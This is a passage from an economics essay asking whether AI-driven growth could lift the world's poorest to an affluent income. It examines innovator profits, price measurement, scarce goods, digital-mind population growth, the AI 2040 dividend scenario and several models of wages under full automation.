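Light was not unusual in this respect. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) estimated that American companies had kept a minuscule fraction of the value of new technology as extra profit. A 2004 version of the study put the fraction at about 2.2%. In that version, innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, then lost about a fifth of their remaining extra profit each year as others caught up. If an invention saved society $100 a year, the inventor would make $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about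 $35 in all, while the saving would continue indefinitely.

AI companies and their investors could end up with more than 2% of the income from AI. Nordhaus measured only the extra profit from being first, and left out the ordinary return that people get for owning machines and buildings. In a fully automated economy, those ordinary returns could make up nearly all income, even if competition were fierce and no innovator made extra profit.

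AI companies might also keep more of the extra profit than earlier innovators did. Suppose nobody would buy a service at $10, and sales rise by one unit for each dollar the price falls. A monopoly with costs of $8 a unit makes the most money by charging $9. If AI cuts its costs to zero, its most profitable price is $5, whereas competing companies would have to charge almost nothing. Buyers still benefit from the monopoly's lower price, but the monopoly keeps two thirds of the total gain.

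How closely AI markets will resemble this depends on how fast rivals can catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already compete for the same customers, and AI could make imitation easier. But few companies can afford the computers, and a company with the best AI could use it to improve its products faster than others could copy them. Few of the innovators in Nordhaus's data had that advantage, so his average, though good evidence about ordinary competition, is much weaker evidence about an industry in which one company pulls away. Even if AI companies compete, a monopoly in chips or electricity could raise its prices and absorb the savings.

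Cheaper goods help only people who have money to spend. Someone whose wages fall by 95% while prices fall by 90% is half as well off as before, and someone with no income can't buy bread at any price. The gains are also proportional to spending, so if every price fell by half, a person who spends $1,000 a year would save $500 and a person who spends $1 million would save $500,000. At best, falling prices have the same effect as raising everyone's income by the same percentage. To bring someone on $3 a day up to the benchmark, prices would have to fall to about 1/91 of their current level.

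Prices would have to fall that much for almost everything people buy. If a tenth of a household's spending went on things that never got cheaper, the cost of what it buys now could fall by at most 90%. By that measure, no amount of progress elsewhere could make the household more than ten times richer.

### Why "today's purchasing power" is ambiguous

Other measures would give that household a much larger gain. In a simple example, a family spends $500 a year on housing and $500 on digital services. The services then become a thousand times cheaper, while the rent and the family's spending on each stay the same. What the family now buys would have cost $500,500 at the old prices, so by this measure it is about 500 times richer. Its old purchases would cost $500.50 at the new prices, so by this measure it is about twice as rich. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two (the square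 root of their product), which gives a 32-fold gain even though the family still lives in the same home.

The gap between these answers is small when prices change slowly and at similar rates, but it could be enormous after a hundredfold economic expansion led by machines. An economist could then report that the poorest had passed $100,000 "in today's purchasing power" even if they had unlimited tutoring, films and legal advice but lived in a single room.

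A stricter test is whether the poorest person could buy the same things an affluent person buys today. Suppose an affluent person spends $30,000 of a $100,000 budget on housing, and everything else becomes a hundred times cheaper. Living the same way would then cost $30,700 a year. Someone with $10,000 would fail the test, even though they could buy far more of everything except housing than the affluent person does now. This test is the closest to the optimistic claim, and its result depends on the goods that are slowest to become cheap.

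Official statistics can also err in the other direction, by missing improvements. According to *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, conventional price indexes have overstated the rise in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. A typical index tracks the price of candles, then lamps, then bulbs and electricity, but largely misses how much more light people get for their money with each switch, so it makes growth in light consumption look far too slow. Statistics could miss gains from AI in the same way. If AI produced a cheap cure for dementia, a person with a measured income of $40,000 would have something that no billionaire can buy today. The factor for light can't be applied to the whole economy, though, because lighting improved exceptionally fast and some services, such as haircuts, have hardly improved at all.

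### Land and other things that stay scarce

Some goods can't become cheap for everyone. Economists call a good positional if its supply can't grow, or if its value depends on other people having less of it. Flats overlooking Central Park and places at the most admired university are both positional. If everyone became a hundred times richer, the number of these flats would stay about the same and their price would probably rise about a hundredfold.

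How much of such goods people can get depends on how their income compares with other people's. If output were a hundred times today's, it would average $2.7 million per person, and someone with a minimum income of $100,000 would have 3.7% of that average. A person living on about $1,000 a year, which is below the extreme-poverty line, is in the same relative position now. Someone on the minimum income would therefore be about as likely to outbid others for land in the best places, or for a famous surgeon's time, as an extremely poor person is today.

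Housing is the most serious case because everyone needs some. The positional part of a home is mostly its location, and machines could make the building itself cheap. There is more than a hectare of habitable land for each person alive, though much of it is far from jobs. If people no longer had to live near work, or if transport became much faster and cheaper, many more places would be attractive to live in. Cheap construction would also let builders fit more good homes on the same land. In such a world, the poorest could probably have spacious, comfortable houses, though they could not all live where they would most like to.

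### If the number of claimants grew too

The floor formula divides output by N, the number of people who share it. If output and N both grow a hundredfold, the floor doesn't change. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population normally grows with output, because when people have more to eat, more of their children survive, until each person is back near subsistence.

Ordinary population growth is far too slow to have this effect soon. Statistics Times reports growth of 0.83% this year and a shrinking population by 2084. Even if people stopped dying tomorrow, the current 130 million or so births a year would increase the population by only about 1.6% annually, far below economic growth of 10% or 30%.

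Digital minds could multiply much faster. The economist Robin Hanson has written about software copies of human brains since the 1990s, most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016). Suppose a copy can earn $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people keep making them, and the copies compete for work until the wage falls close to $1. Humans can't live on that, and the copies have little to spare. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that average income could fall to the cost of staying alive even if the new economy began with great wealth for each mind. The minds that chose to copy themselves would make up more and more of the population, and they could keep copying until income reached that level.

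Paying a dividend to digital minds as well as humans would leave less for each human. In a world a hundred times richer, 4% of output divided among 8.3 billion humans would give each of them about $107,000. If 83 billion digital minds also had an equal claim, the payment would fall to less than $10,000. And as long as the dividend was larger than the cost of running a mind, anyone who could collect a copy's dividend would profit by making more copies.

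Trammell and Korinek estimate that there are enough chips for 10 million virtual researchers, and that this number doubles every ten months. If the doubling continues and the software becomes as efficient as a brain, in about eight years there could be enough chips for more virtual researchers than there are humans.

The simplest reply is that AI systems are tools. If they have no interests of their own, copying them raises output without adding claimants, and the extra copies are the reason the poorest can become richer. This reply fails if some AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally, and nobody can settle whether they do by deciding in advance who counts. Even so, $100,000 a year would be a strange benchmark for a mind that needs no food or housing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out that such minds might get much more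 wellbeing than humans do from the same resources, so giving each of them a good life might require few resources.

Another reply is that Malthus has been wrong about rich countries for more than a century, because people there had fewer children as they grew richer. Hanson regards this as a brief exception and has called the present a "dreamtime". A general preference for small families may limit a human population for a few centuries, since even a minority who want many children take decades to raise each generation. It would not limit minds that can copy themselves in minutes, because if even one of them wanted copies, those copies could outnumber all the other minds.

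Society could also control who joins the pool. A law might require anyone who creates a digital mind to give it enough capital to live on, much as parents must support their children. Or existing people could hold fixed claims, such as shares in the companies that own the machines, which newcomers would not dilute. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects humans who own assets to do well for this reason, but he expects humans without assets to be in serious trouble. Either rule would need enforcement nearly everywhere, because one country that allowed free copying could produce most of the world's minds.

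These controls matter more over longer periods, since output can't grow for ever on a finite planet. A population growing by 1% a year multiplies five thousandfold in about 860 years, and energy use could grow only about that much before humanity was using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. So the Malthusian argument is weak as a forecast for the next few human generations, provided that digital minds either have no claim to a share or come with their own means of support. Over thousands of years, a high floor would need some lasting limit on the number of claimants.

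## What do the detailed optimistic scenarios describe?

Optimistic writing about AI usually describes abundance without specifying how much anyone would get. A few scenarios give amounts or name something people would own, so readers can compare them with the affluent benchmark of $100,000 a year. The most detailed is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters.

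### AI 2040: capped growth and a dividend

Plan A, a scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, recommends a course of action to governments and predicts what would happen if they followed it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the team put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

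In the scenario, AI matches top human experts at almost every task by about 2035 and then nearly stops improving while researchers work on making it safe. The economy keeps growing because companies keep adding computers and robots. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. That would bring output per person to about $5.4 million, and giving everyone on Earth at least $100,000 would take less than 2% of world output.

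Governments limit how fast the number of robots and AI chips can grow, and companies need a permit for each one. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build and would earn its owner $250,000 over its life, after running costs. Without a limit, companies would keep building robots until competition pushed those earnings down towards $50,000. The limit keeps robots scarce, so each one still earns $250,000 and a company would pay up to $200,000 for a permit. The government that sells the permit then receives most of the robot's profit, without owning any robots or AI companies.

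The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's 2032 limits for the United States as 80 million robots and computing equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A robot permit costs about $200,000, so permits for all 80 million would be worth $16 trillion. The government pays most of its permit revenue to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". At $45,000 for each of about 270 million adults, the dividend would cost about $12 trillion. Robot permits could therefore fund the first payments without the fees on computing.

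Accounts of the later amounts differ. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports a dividend that starts at $45,000 in 2032. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and gives a higher figure for 2035. Only Benzinga gives amounts for the rest of the world, which go to about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China. China is left out because it has an AI boom of its own.

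| Recipients | Year | Yearly payment | Compared with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 2032 | $45,000 (Benzinga) | 45% |
| Americans | 2033 | $25,000 (Astral Codex Ten) | 25% |
| Americans | 2035 | $1 million (Benzinga) or $1.6 million (Astral Codex Ten) | 10 to 16 times |
| Americans | 2040 | $10 million (Benzinga) | 100 times |
| Adults outside the US and China | At first | $1,200 (Benzinga) | 1.2% |
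| Adults outside the US and China | 2035 | $10,000 (Benzinga) | 10% |

By 2035, the dividend alone puts American adults far above the benchmark. They would need it, since only 8% of Americans still have paid work a year or two later. The world's poorest are still far below the benchmark in 2035. Even if their $10,000 payment bought three times as much in Malawi as in the United States, it would be worth less than a third of the benchmark. But it would raise the income of someone on the extreme-poverty line from $1,095 a year to about $11,000, and the payments would end poverty as the World Bank now measures it. A family of two adults and three children would receive $20,000, or about $11 a day each, which is more than the Bank's higher line of $8.30 a day.

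Americans could not close this gap in 2035 even by sharing everything. Their dividend would cost about $270 trillion and the payments abroad another $40 trillion, and dividing the total equally among all recipients would give each adult about $73,000. In 2040 they could close it easily, because the American dividend would cost $2,700 trillion and 15% of that would pay $100,000 to each of the 4 billion adults elsewhere. Whether the poorest become affluent in this scenario therefore depends on how much Americans agree to share.

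The AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to rise 200-fold along with output. A 200-fold rise would bring the income of someone on the poverty line to $219,000 a year, but the payments abroad would raise it only about tenfold by 2035. Alexander writes that other countries accept the rules in exchange for AI access, data centres and a share of the wealth. He adds that the offer isn't strictly necessary and calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario." The richest version of the scenario thus has a weaker mechanism for paying the poorest people than for paying Americans.

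### How much of AI 2040 comes from a model

The 2035 dividend looks too large for the economy to pay. American output is about $32 trillion this year, and the scenario has it growing by 50% in 2032 and by a little over 80% a year after that. If output grew by 5% a year until 2031, it would reach about $360 trillion in 2035. A dividend of $1 million per adult would take three quarters of that, and $1.6 million would exceed it. An economy growing by 80% a year also has to reinvest heavily, so Americans would have to put much of their dividend back into machines.

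Falling prices might explain the discrepancy. Alexander says his dollar amounts allow for extreme deflation, and such adjustments can greatly overstate how much better people live. The 2035 amounts are therefore weak evidence of how rich Americans would be, but better evidence that they would pass the benchmark, since a tenth of the lower amount would be enough.

The growth rates come from a model and depend mostly on two of its assumptions. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the model assumes that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers, and that tasks only people can do add very little to output. The second assumption removes the bottlenecks that lead Jones and Tonetti to expect slower growth.

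Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that robots would become reliable, legal to deploy and easy to fit into companies as quickly as the model requires. The AI Futures Project replies, in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that it has published detailed arguments for fast adoption and that Krier engages with none of them. The complaint is fair, since Krier's critique offers no rival estimate. But the doubt remains, because both sides are arguing about how long it would take to replace most of a country's workers with machines, and no country has yet done this.

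*Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the scenario's policies, but its guess is that output would grow more slowly than in the scenario, by 30% to 60% a year. After ten years, the economy would be 14 to 110 times larger. A worldwide floor of $100,000 would then take 27% of output at the lower rate and 3.4% at the higher one, compared with less than 2% in the scenario.

The scenario mostly assumes its political conditions. Alexander explains that the writers let the American government make only good decisions, while other governments act in their own interests. He attributes voters' support for the dividend to trustworthy AI advisers, which persuade people that the alternative is mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners. The scenario therefore shows how a government could pay for sharing the gains, but is little help in judging whether one would want to share them.

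### Living like Qatari citizens

The second scenario comes from *Life after work*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025). They accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but they think most people would become much richer anyway because they would live on investments, property and public payments. The scenario needs no new kind of tax and no treaty with China. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

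The scenarios begin with the history of child labor. Farm and factory families once needed their children's wages, until machines made parents productive enough to do without that income. Societies then sent children to school and outlawed most of their work. The comparison shows that people can stop earning and live better. But those children had parents who earned more than before and wanted to support them, while an adult who loses a job to a robot has no such relationship with the robot's owner.

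Their other comparison is with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month, or about $68,400 a year, which is roughly two thirds of the affluent benchmark. The argument is that after full automation, everyone could be in the position of Qatari citizens, with trillions of digital workers and robots in place of the migrants.

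Qatar is good evidence that a population can live well when other people do nearly all the work, but weaker evidence that this happens automatically. Most of the Qatari government's revenue comes from oil and gas, and citizens are rich largely because they have a claim on that revenue through their state. Migrant workers live in the same country without that claim. A farmer in Malawi would similarly have no claim on the wealth produced by robots if the robots, and the governments that could tax them, were all in the United States and China.

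Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold increase in output a "very conservative" estimate for full automation. If tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the United States could fix the shortfall in Social Security (its public pension system), lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average. The essay doesn't give the revenue figures behind this sum.

Paying $150,000 a year to each of 270 million adults would cost about $40 trillion a year, or about 13% of an economy ten times the size of today's. Social Security's income is about $1.4 trillion a year now, and ten times as much would pay each adult only about $52,000. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in total in the 2025 fiscal year. If that also grew tenfold, the payments would take nearly four fifths of it and leave about $11 trillion, roughly twice what the government now spends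 on everything except Social Security. The government could therefore afford the payments if other federal spending only doubled while the economy grew tenfold.

The assumption that revenue would grow with output is harder to defend. Payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, bring in about a third of federal revenue. Income tax brings in about half, much of it also from wages, and corporate income tax less than a tenth. If wages collapsed, as the essay predicts, most of this revenue would disappear just as people came to depend on it. Congress could replace it by taxing profits, machines or consumption. The $150,000 therefore depends on a large change in the tax system that the essay doesn't mention.

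Barnett and colleagues expect politics to favour redistribution because it has done so before. Social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now, and rich people have failed to abolish progressive taxes that they would presumably like to avoid. This history supports the prediction, though governments built these social programmes while most adults were earning wages and paying tax on them.

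The essay is also mainly about rich countries. It concedes that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might live badly or even starve, but considers this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies." It gives no figure for anyone else. If the whole world became ten times richer and paid out the same 13% of output equally, each person would get about $34,000, a third of the affluence benchmark that the same policy would let every American adult reach.

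### A moon from a billionaire

Alexander has also argued that ordinary people would be rich even if governments failed to redistribute wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that a few owners of AI will take everything and leave the rest in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks this is unlikely, and that they would be fine even if it happened. He notes that Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, and argues that if Amodei ended up owning galaxies, the worst that could happen to someone else would be to own a moon in one of them, made habitable by machines.

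Alexander was joking about the moon, but he explained the argument behind the joke in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. People without savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of wealth. After millionfold growth, which would mean expanding into the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects future redistribution to be sufficient.

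These fractions are enough to maintain people's current incomes, which would reassure a software engineer but not someone living on $3 a day. Raising everyone's income to $100,000 a year would take 3.7% of output after hundredfold growth and 0.00037% after millionfold growth. Alexander acknowledges that poor people still have a hard time and says he wasn't writing for them.

His point about growth still holds for the poorest if the economy becomes large enough. Suppose one founder received 1% of world income and gave away a tenth of it, in equal amounts to everyone. World output would have to grow about 3,700-fold before that gift alone paid $100,000 a person. If output grew only a hundredfold, people who gave away a tenth of their income would together need to receive 37% of world income to pay the same amount. They would also have to give the money to everyone, whereas donors today usually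 choose particular causes and often favour their own country.

Alexander calculates the fractions, but he assumes that the rich will be generous. He has some evidence, since several people who are getting rich from AI have said they want to give after the technology matures. But a pledge isn't legally binding, and the donors who signed it did so when governments and public opinion could still put pressure on them. Someone who controlled most of the world's machines could change their mind without consequence. Alexander also treats coups and rule by a tiny group as serious dangers, and says that workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before growth makes anyone generous.

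### What a galaxy might cost

The epilogue of *AI 2040* contains a plan for dividing up galaxies, which machines might eventually settle and which would give their owners far more energy and material than Earth can provide. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people receive claims on resources in space and can sell those claims for assets on Earth. About 10% goes to people who have behaved altruistically. The AI Futures Project also considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a gradual release in which people divide 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium.

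The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has made a low-confidence estimate of what such a claim might be worth. The matter within reach is enough for roughly 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. If people valued all of them as highly as the world's current assets, which are worth about $500 trillion, each galaxy would cost $25,000. Using only the $260 trillion in assets that investors can easily buy and sell gives a price of $13,000. Kwa's lower limit is about $250, because he thinks that if all the galaxies sold for less than 1% of world assets, the sale would look so unfair that a later government would cancel it.

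The prices are the amounts someone would have to invest in the stock market today, assuming the investment grows as fast as the world's total wealth. The average person's wealth is about $60,000, enough to buy at least two galaxies. Someone with no savings could buy none, so low prices alone would not help the poorest.

Free claims to galaxies would help the poorest much more. Equal shares would give each of today's 8.3 billion people about 2.4 galaxies. If investments had grown 200-fold by 2040, like output in the scenario, each person's share would sell for between $120,000 and $12 million at Kwa's prices. At a 4% return, the proceeds would earn between $4,800 and $480,000 a year. The top of that range would make the poorest person on Earth affluent, while the bottom is less than half of what the dividend abroad had reached by 2035.

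Sellers might also get a poor price. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes prohibiting sales of the most important claims, and objects to permanent inequality even if everyone is rich. Poor people would face the most pressure to sell early, so a waiting period would protect them only if they had something else to live on in the meantime.

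Kwa's result follows from his inputs, but the main input, that people would pay about as much for distant galaxies as for everything on Earth, is a guess, because no market for galaxies exists. Buyers would also have to believe that others would respect their claims across vast distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that at such distances, neighbours might not hear of a conquest for millions of years.

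### Utopias without a price

Philosophers have described good futures in more detail than economists have, but with fewer numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" that sets a much higher standard than a minimum income. About a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

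MacAskill and Moorhouse assume this society exists and ask how good it would be. They argue that it could still fall far short of the best possible future, for instance if its members made a serious moral mistake about digital minds without noticing.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) also starts after the economic problem is over. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits, people govern themselves well and nobody needs to work. Most of the book is about what would give people's lives purpose when machines could do everything better.

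## Who would receive the income if machines did most of the work?

In most of these scenarios, people live on dividends, investments or gifts, because hardly anyone earns a wage. Today, about 60% of income goes to labour. If machines did most of the work and their owners did not share the proceeds, people who owned nothing would have to live on whatever they could still earn by working.

### Why automation has raised wages so far

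A carpenter with a better saw can build more in a day, so employers will pay more for a day of her time. Most machines of the past two centuries have had a similar effect. They took over some tasks, but people still had to do the rest, and an hour of that work became more valuable. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two hundred years later about 1% did, according to Ben Thompson's *AI and the Human Condition* in Stratechery. Food became cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and companies needed workers to make them.

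Even highly automated industries still depend on people. The economist Philip Trammell gave the example of American computers and electronics in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. About half of the income from these products still goes to workers, counting everyone along the supply chain, including the people who build the factories' machines. The history of automation is therefore good evidence only about machines that still need people somewhere.

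Wages have also taken a long time to catch up with output. The economic historian Robert Allen named one such period, during the British Industrial Revolution, "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) cites Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. The rate of profit doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century (Allen, 2009, *Engels' pause*), and wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century, by which time many people who had started work in 1800 would have died.

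Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but disputes that employers kept the difference. Wages grew about as fast as productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made rather than what they bought, and labour's share of income changed little. A mill worker's pay might have bought much more cloth but hardly any more bread. Whether or not employers gained at workers' expense, living standards rose slowly for two generations. Wages could recover because factories still needed workers. Under full automation, factories wouldn't need them, so wages might not recover.

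### What a person could earn next to a machine

If a robot can clean an office for $2 an hour, an employer who cares only about a clean office won't pay a person more than $2. The machine's cost caps the wage, and the cap falls as machines get cheaper.

Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot costs $1 an hour to run and can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in that hour, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. An hour of the person's cooking saves six minutes of the robot's time, which is worth 10 cents. An hour of the person's writing saves 36 seconds, which is worth 1 cent. The person should therefore cook, but an employer would pay at most 10 cents an hour for it. The principle implies that some work is worth hiring a person to do, but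 not that the wage would be enough to live on.

Another reply is that prices would fall too. If the robot cooks 100 meals for $1, and the ingredients cost nothing, a meal costs 1 cent. The cook's hourly wage of 10 cents then buys ten meals, as many as the cook can make by hand in an hour, or ten reports, when the cook could have written only one. In this simple world, the cook is slightly better off than before the robot arrived.

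*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) turns this reasoning into a model of the whole economy. In the model, a task is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food, and supplementary if it can, as with crafts or hospitality. As computing power grows, machines eventually take over every bottleneck. A person's wage then equals the value of the computing needed to replace them in the task where they are hardest to replace, which in the example is cooking. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

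If all work is a bottleneck, output in the model becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers receive A·H, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). If machines could do 99 times as much work as all people, the labour share would be 1%, compared with about 60% now.

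Workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before. Restrepo proves this by imagining that some of them move to a zone without AI and work as they used to. They would produce what they did before, and the rest of the economy would lose only their contribution to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If their old output were worth more than their new wages, moving would raise total output, and in a competitive market they would already have moved.

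The result covers total wages, so some people could still lose much of their income. A surgeon who earns a lot because few people can operate would lose that premium as soon as a machine could operate too. Restrepo expects a gradual change if computing power is scarce, because companies would automate each task only when they could afford to. If the software is the obstacle, a breakthrough could suddenly cut a whole profession's pay, while people in jobs that machines still can't do earn more than ever.

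Steady wages would bring the world's poorest no closer to the affluent benchmark, since someone earning $3 a day would still earn $3 a day. But in a second version of Restrepo's model, in which AI also does research, wages can rise. Better technology raises the output of each unit of computing, and therefore the pay of a person whose work saves that unit. If computing power grew by 30% a year, and ideas got harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, technology and wages would both grow by about 10% a year. That would take someone from $3 a day to the benchmark within 50 years, even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

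Other models differ on whether machines would ever automate the last essential task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. In their model, wages may rise for ever if there is always more complex work that only people can do, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's equations to allow for physical work that is very expensive to automate, and finds that human labour persists if even one essential physical task stays impossible for machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the lasting bottleneck would instead be the need for people to check what AI systems did and take legal responsibility for it.

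Either bottleneck would make human work extremely valuable, because a vast number of machines would depend on it. But the bottleneck would also hold back growth, so an optimist who wants output to rise a thousandfold can't rely on it to keep wages high unless people get much better at the remaining tasks.

### Wages below subsistence

The cook in the example can live on 10 cents an hour only because the ingredients are free. If a meal's ingredients cost $1, the cook would earn 80 cents in an eight-hour day, too little to buy a single meal. Food needs land, and so do data centres, robot factories and solar panels.

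Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his argument on inputs like land that nobody can make more of. (He later co-wrote the essay that compares the future to Qatar.) He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

L is labour (including AI workers), K is ordinary capital (such as railways and factories), W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. The exponents used here are 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land, which are close to the present shares.

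AI workers might multiply much faster than railways. If labour grew a hundredfold and capital didn't grow, the formula implies that wages would fall by 84%, because each worker would have far fewer tools. If capital also grew a hundredfold, wages would end up only 21% lower, and a modest improvement in technology would make up the difference. But those wages would rent 99% less land, because landowners could charge nearly 80 times as much rent. Whether people could still afford to eat would then depend on how much land machines needed to grow food.

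This is also the weak point in Restrepo's proof that workers can't lose as a group. A zone without AI would need farmland and electricity, and AI companies would bid for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks the harm would be limited because AI would also help supply more energy and usable land. He shows that even without that help, total wages and rents would not fall. But wages alone could fall if rents rose, so this result offers less protection to labourers who own no land than to farmers who own their fields.

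In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, since workers would starve and employers would have to pay the survivors more. AI workers remove this protection because, like Hanson's digital minds, they could work for less than a person needs to live. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

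Barnett expects improving technology to support wages for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore end at some point, but the calculation is little help in predicting whether it will end in the next century. The higher of his two probabilities thus depends on progress slowing long before that limit. Both forecasts cover only wages, and as in the Qatar essay, he is broadly optimistic about people's lives because they could have other income.

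### Work that people want from other people

Some people would still pay to hear a human play the violin if a robot could play it perfectly. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share of income high. In his example, machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction in total, and human services at most 1. The supply of human services stays fixed while machines make more and more goods. As people gain less from each extra machine-made good, they spend a larger share of their money on human services. That share starts at 9%, rises to 52% when machine-made goods are five times as plentiful, and reaches 99% when they are ten times as plentiful.

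Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. Today people spend almost none of their money on singers, because they now buy cars, phones and antibiotics. Even in the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%.

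Services performed by people also take up their customers' time. A person who prefers robotaxis won't ride with a human driver even if the ride is free. As machine-made entertainment improves, an evening at a concert by human musicians means giving up something better, so the concert may lose its audience however cheap the tickets are.

The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful about what he calls the relational sector, meaning work whose value depends partly on who does it. In *What will be scarce?*, he cites research on how economies moved from farming to factories to services. It found that more than three quarters of the change happened because people wanted different things as they grew richer, and less than a quarter because prices changed. Richer households already spend a larger share of their budgets on restaurants, education and entertainment.

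Imas also ran an experiment with art prints. People would pay 44% more for a print by a human artist if it was the only copy than if there were many. For prints made with AI, the premium was only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that a machine could always make another. The experiment supports the view that some people value human origin for its own sake. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work such as cutting hair, because few customers care whether what they get is unique.

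Imas says care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But hospitals hire nurses today mainly because no machine can do a nurse's job, so this number doesn't show how many patients would pay extra for a human once a machine could. In the interview with Patel, Imas says nobody has collected the data that would settle this, such as how much more people would pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis if machines did everything else.

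Trammell's main objection to Imas is that today's rich people are a bad guide to how people would spend money if everyone were rich. An American on $40,000 a year is about as rich in material terms as a medieval English lord, but spends money differently because most of what Americans buy didn't exist in the Middle Ages. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that the relational sector would remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about poor countries, which have grown by making standard goods for export.

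Thompson thinks people will always want other people, and cites podcasting as a job that nobody could have imagined before it existed. Podcasts may well keep human hosts, but one host can entertain a million listeners, so this sort of work could make a few people very rich without giving most people a living.

Patel also argues that money flows from musicians, nurses and teachers to the owners of machines, unless the owners spend it on human services again. A violinist, for example, spends part of her fee on food, electricity and other things that machines make, but the machines don't buy concert tickets. A few thousand owners could attend only so many concerts, so demand for human work would be much larger if ordinary people had money to spend on it. Wages in the relational sector therefore depend partly on who owns the machines.

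### Why owners used to limit their own gains

Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people, and often earn higher returns. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality therefore tends to grow from generation to generation unless it is interrupted by a war, a tax or an heir who squanders the fortune. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

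In the past, capital became less valuable as owners accumulated more of it. If a town's carpenters rent 100 hammers at $10 a year each, the owners receive $1,000. If the owners then buy another 100 hammers, the extra ones are of little use, and the rent falls to, say, $4 each. The owners now have twice as many hammers but receive only $800, while the carpenters have cheaper tools. Capital and labour are complements here, because adding capital lowers the owners' share of income.

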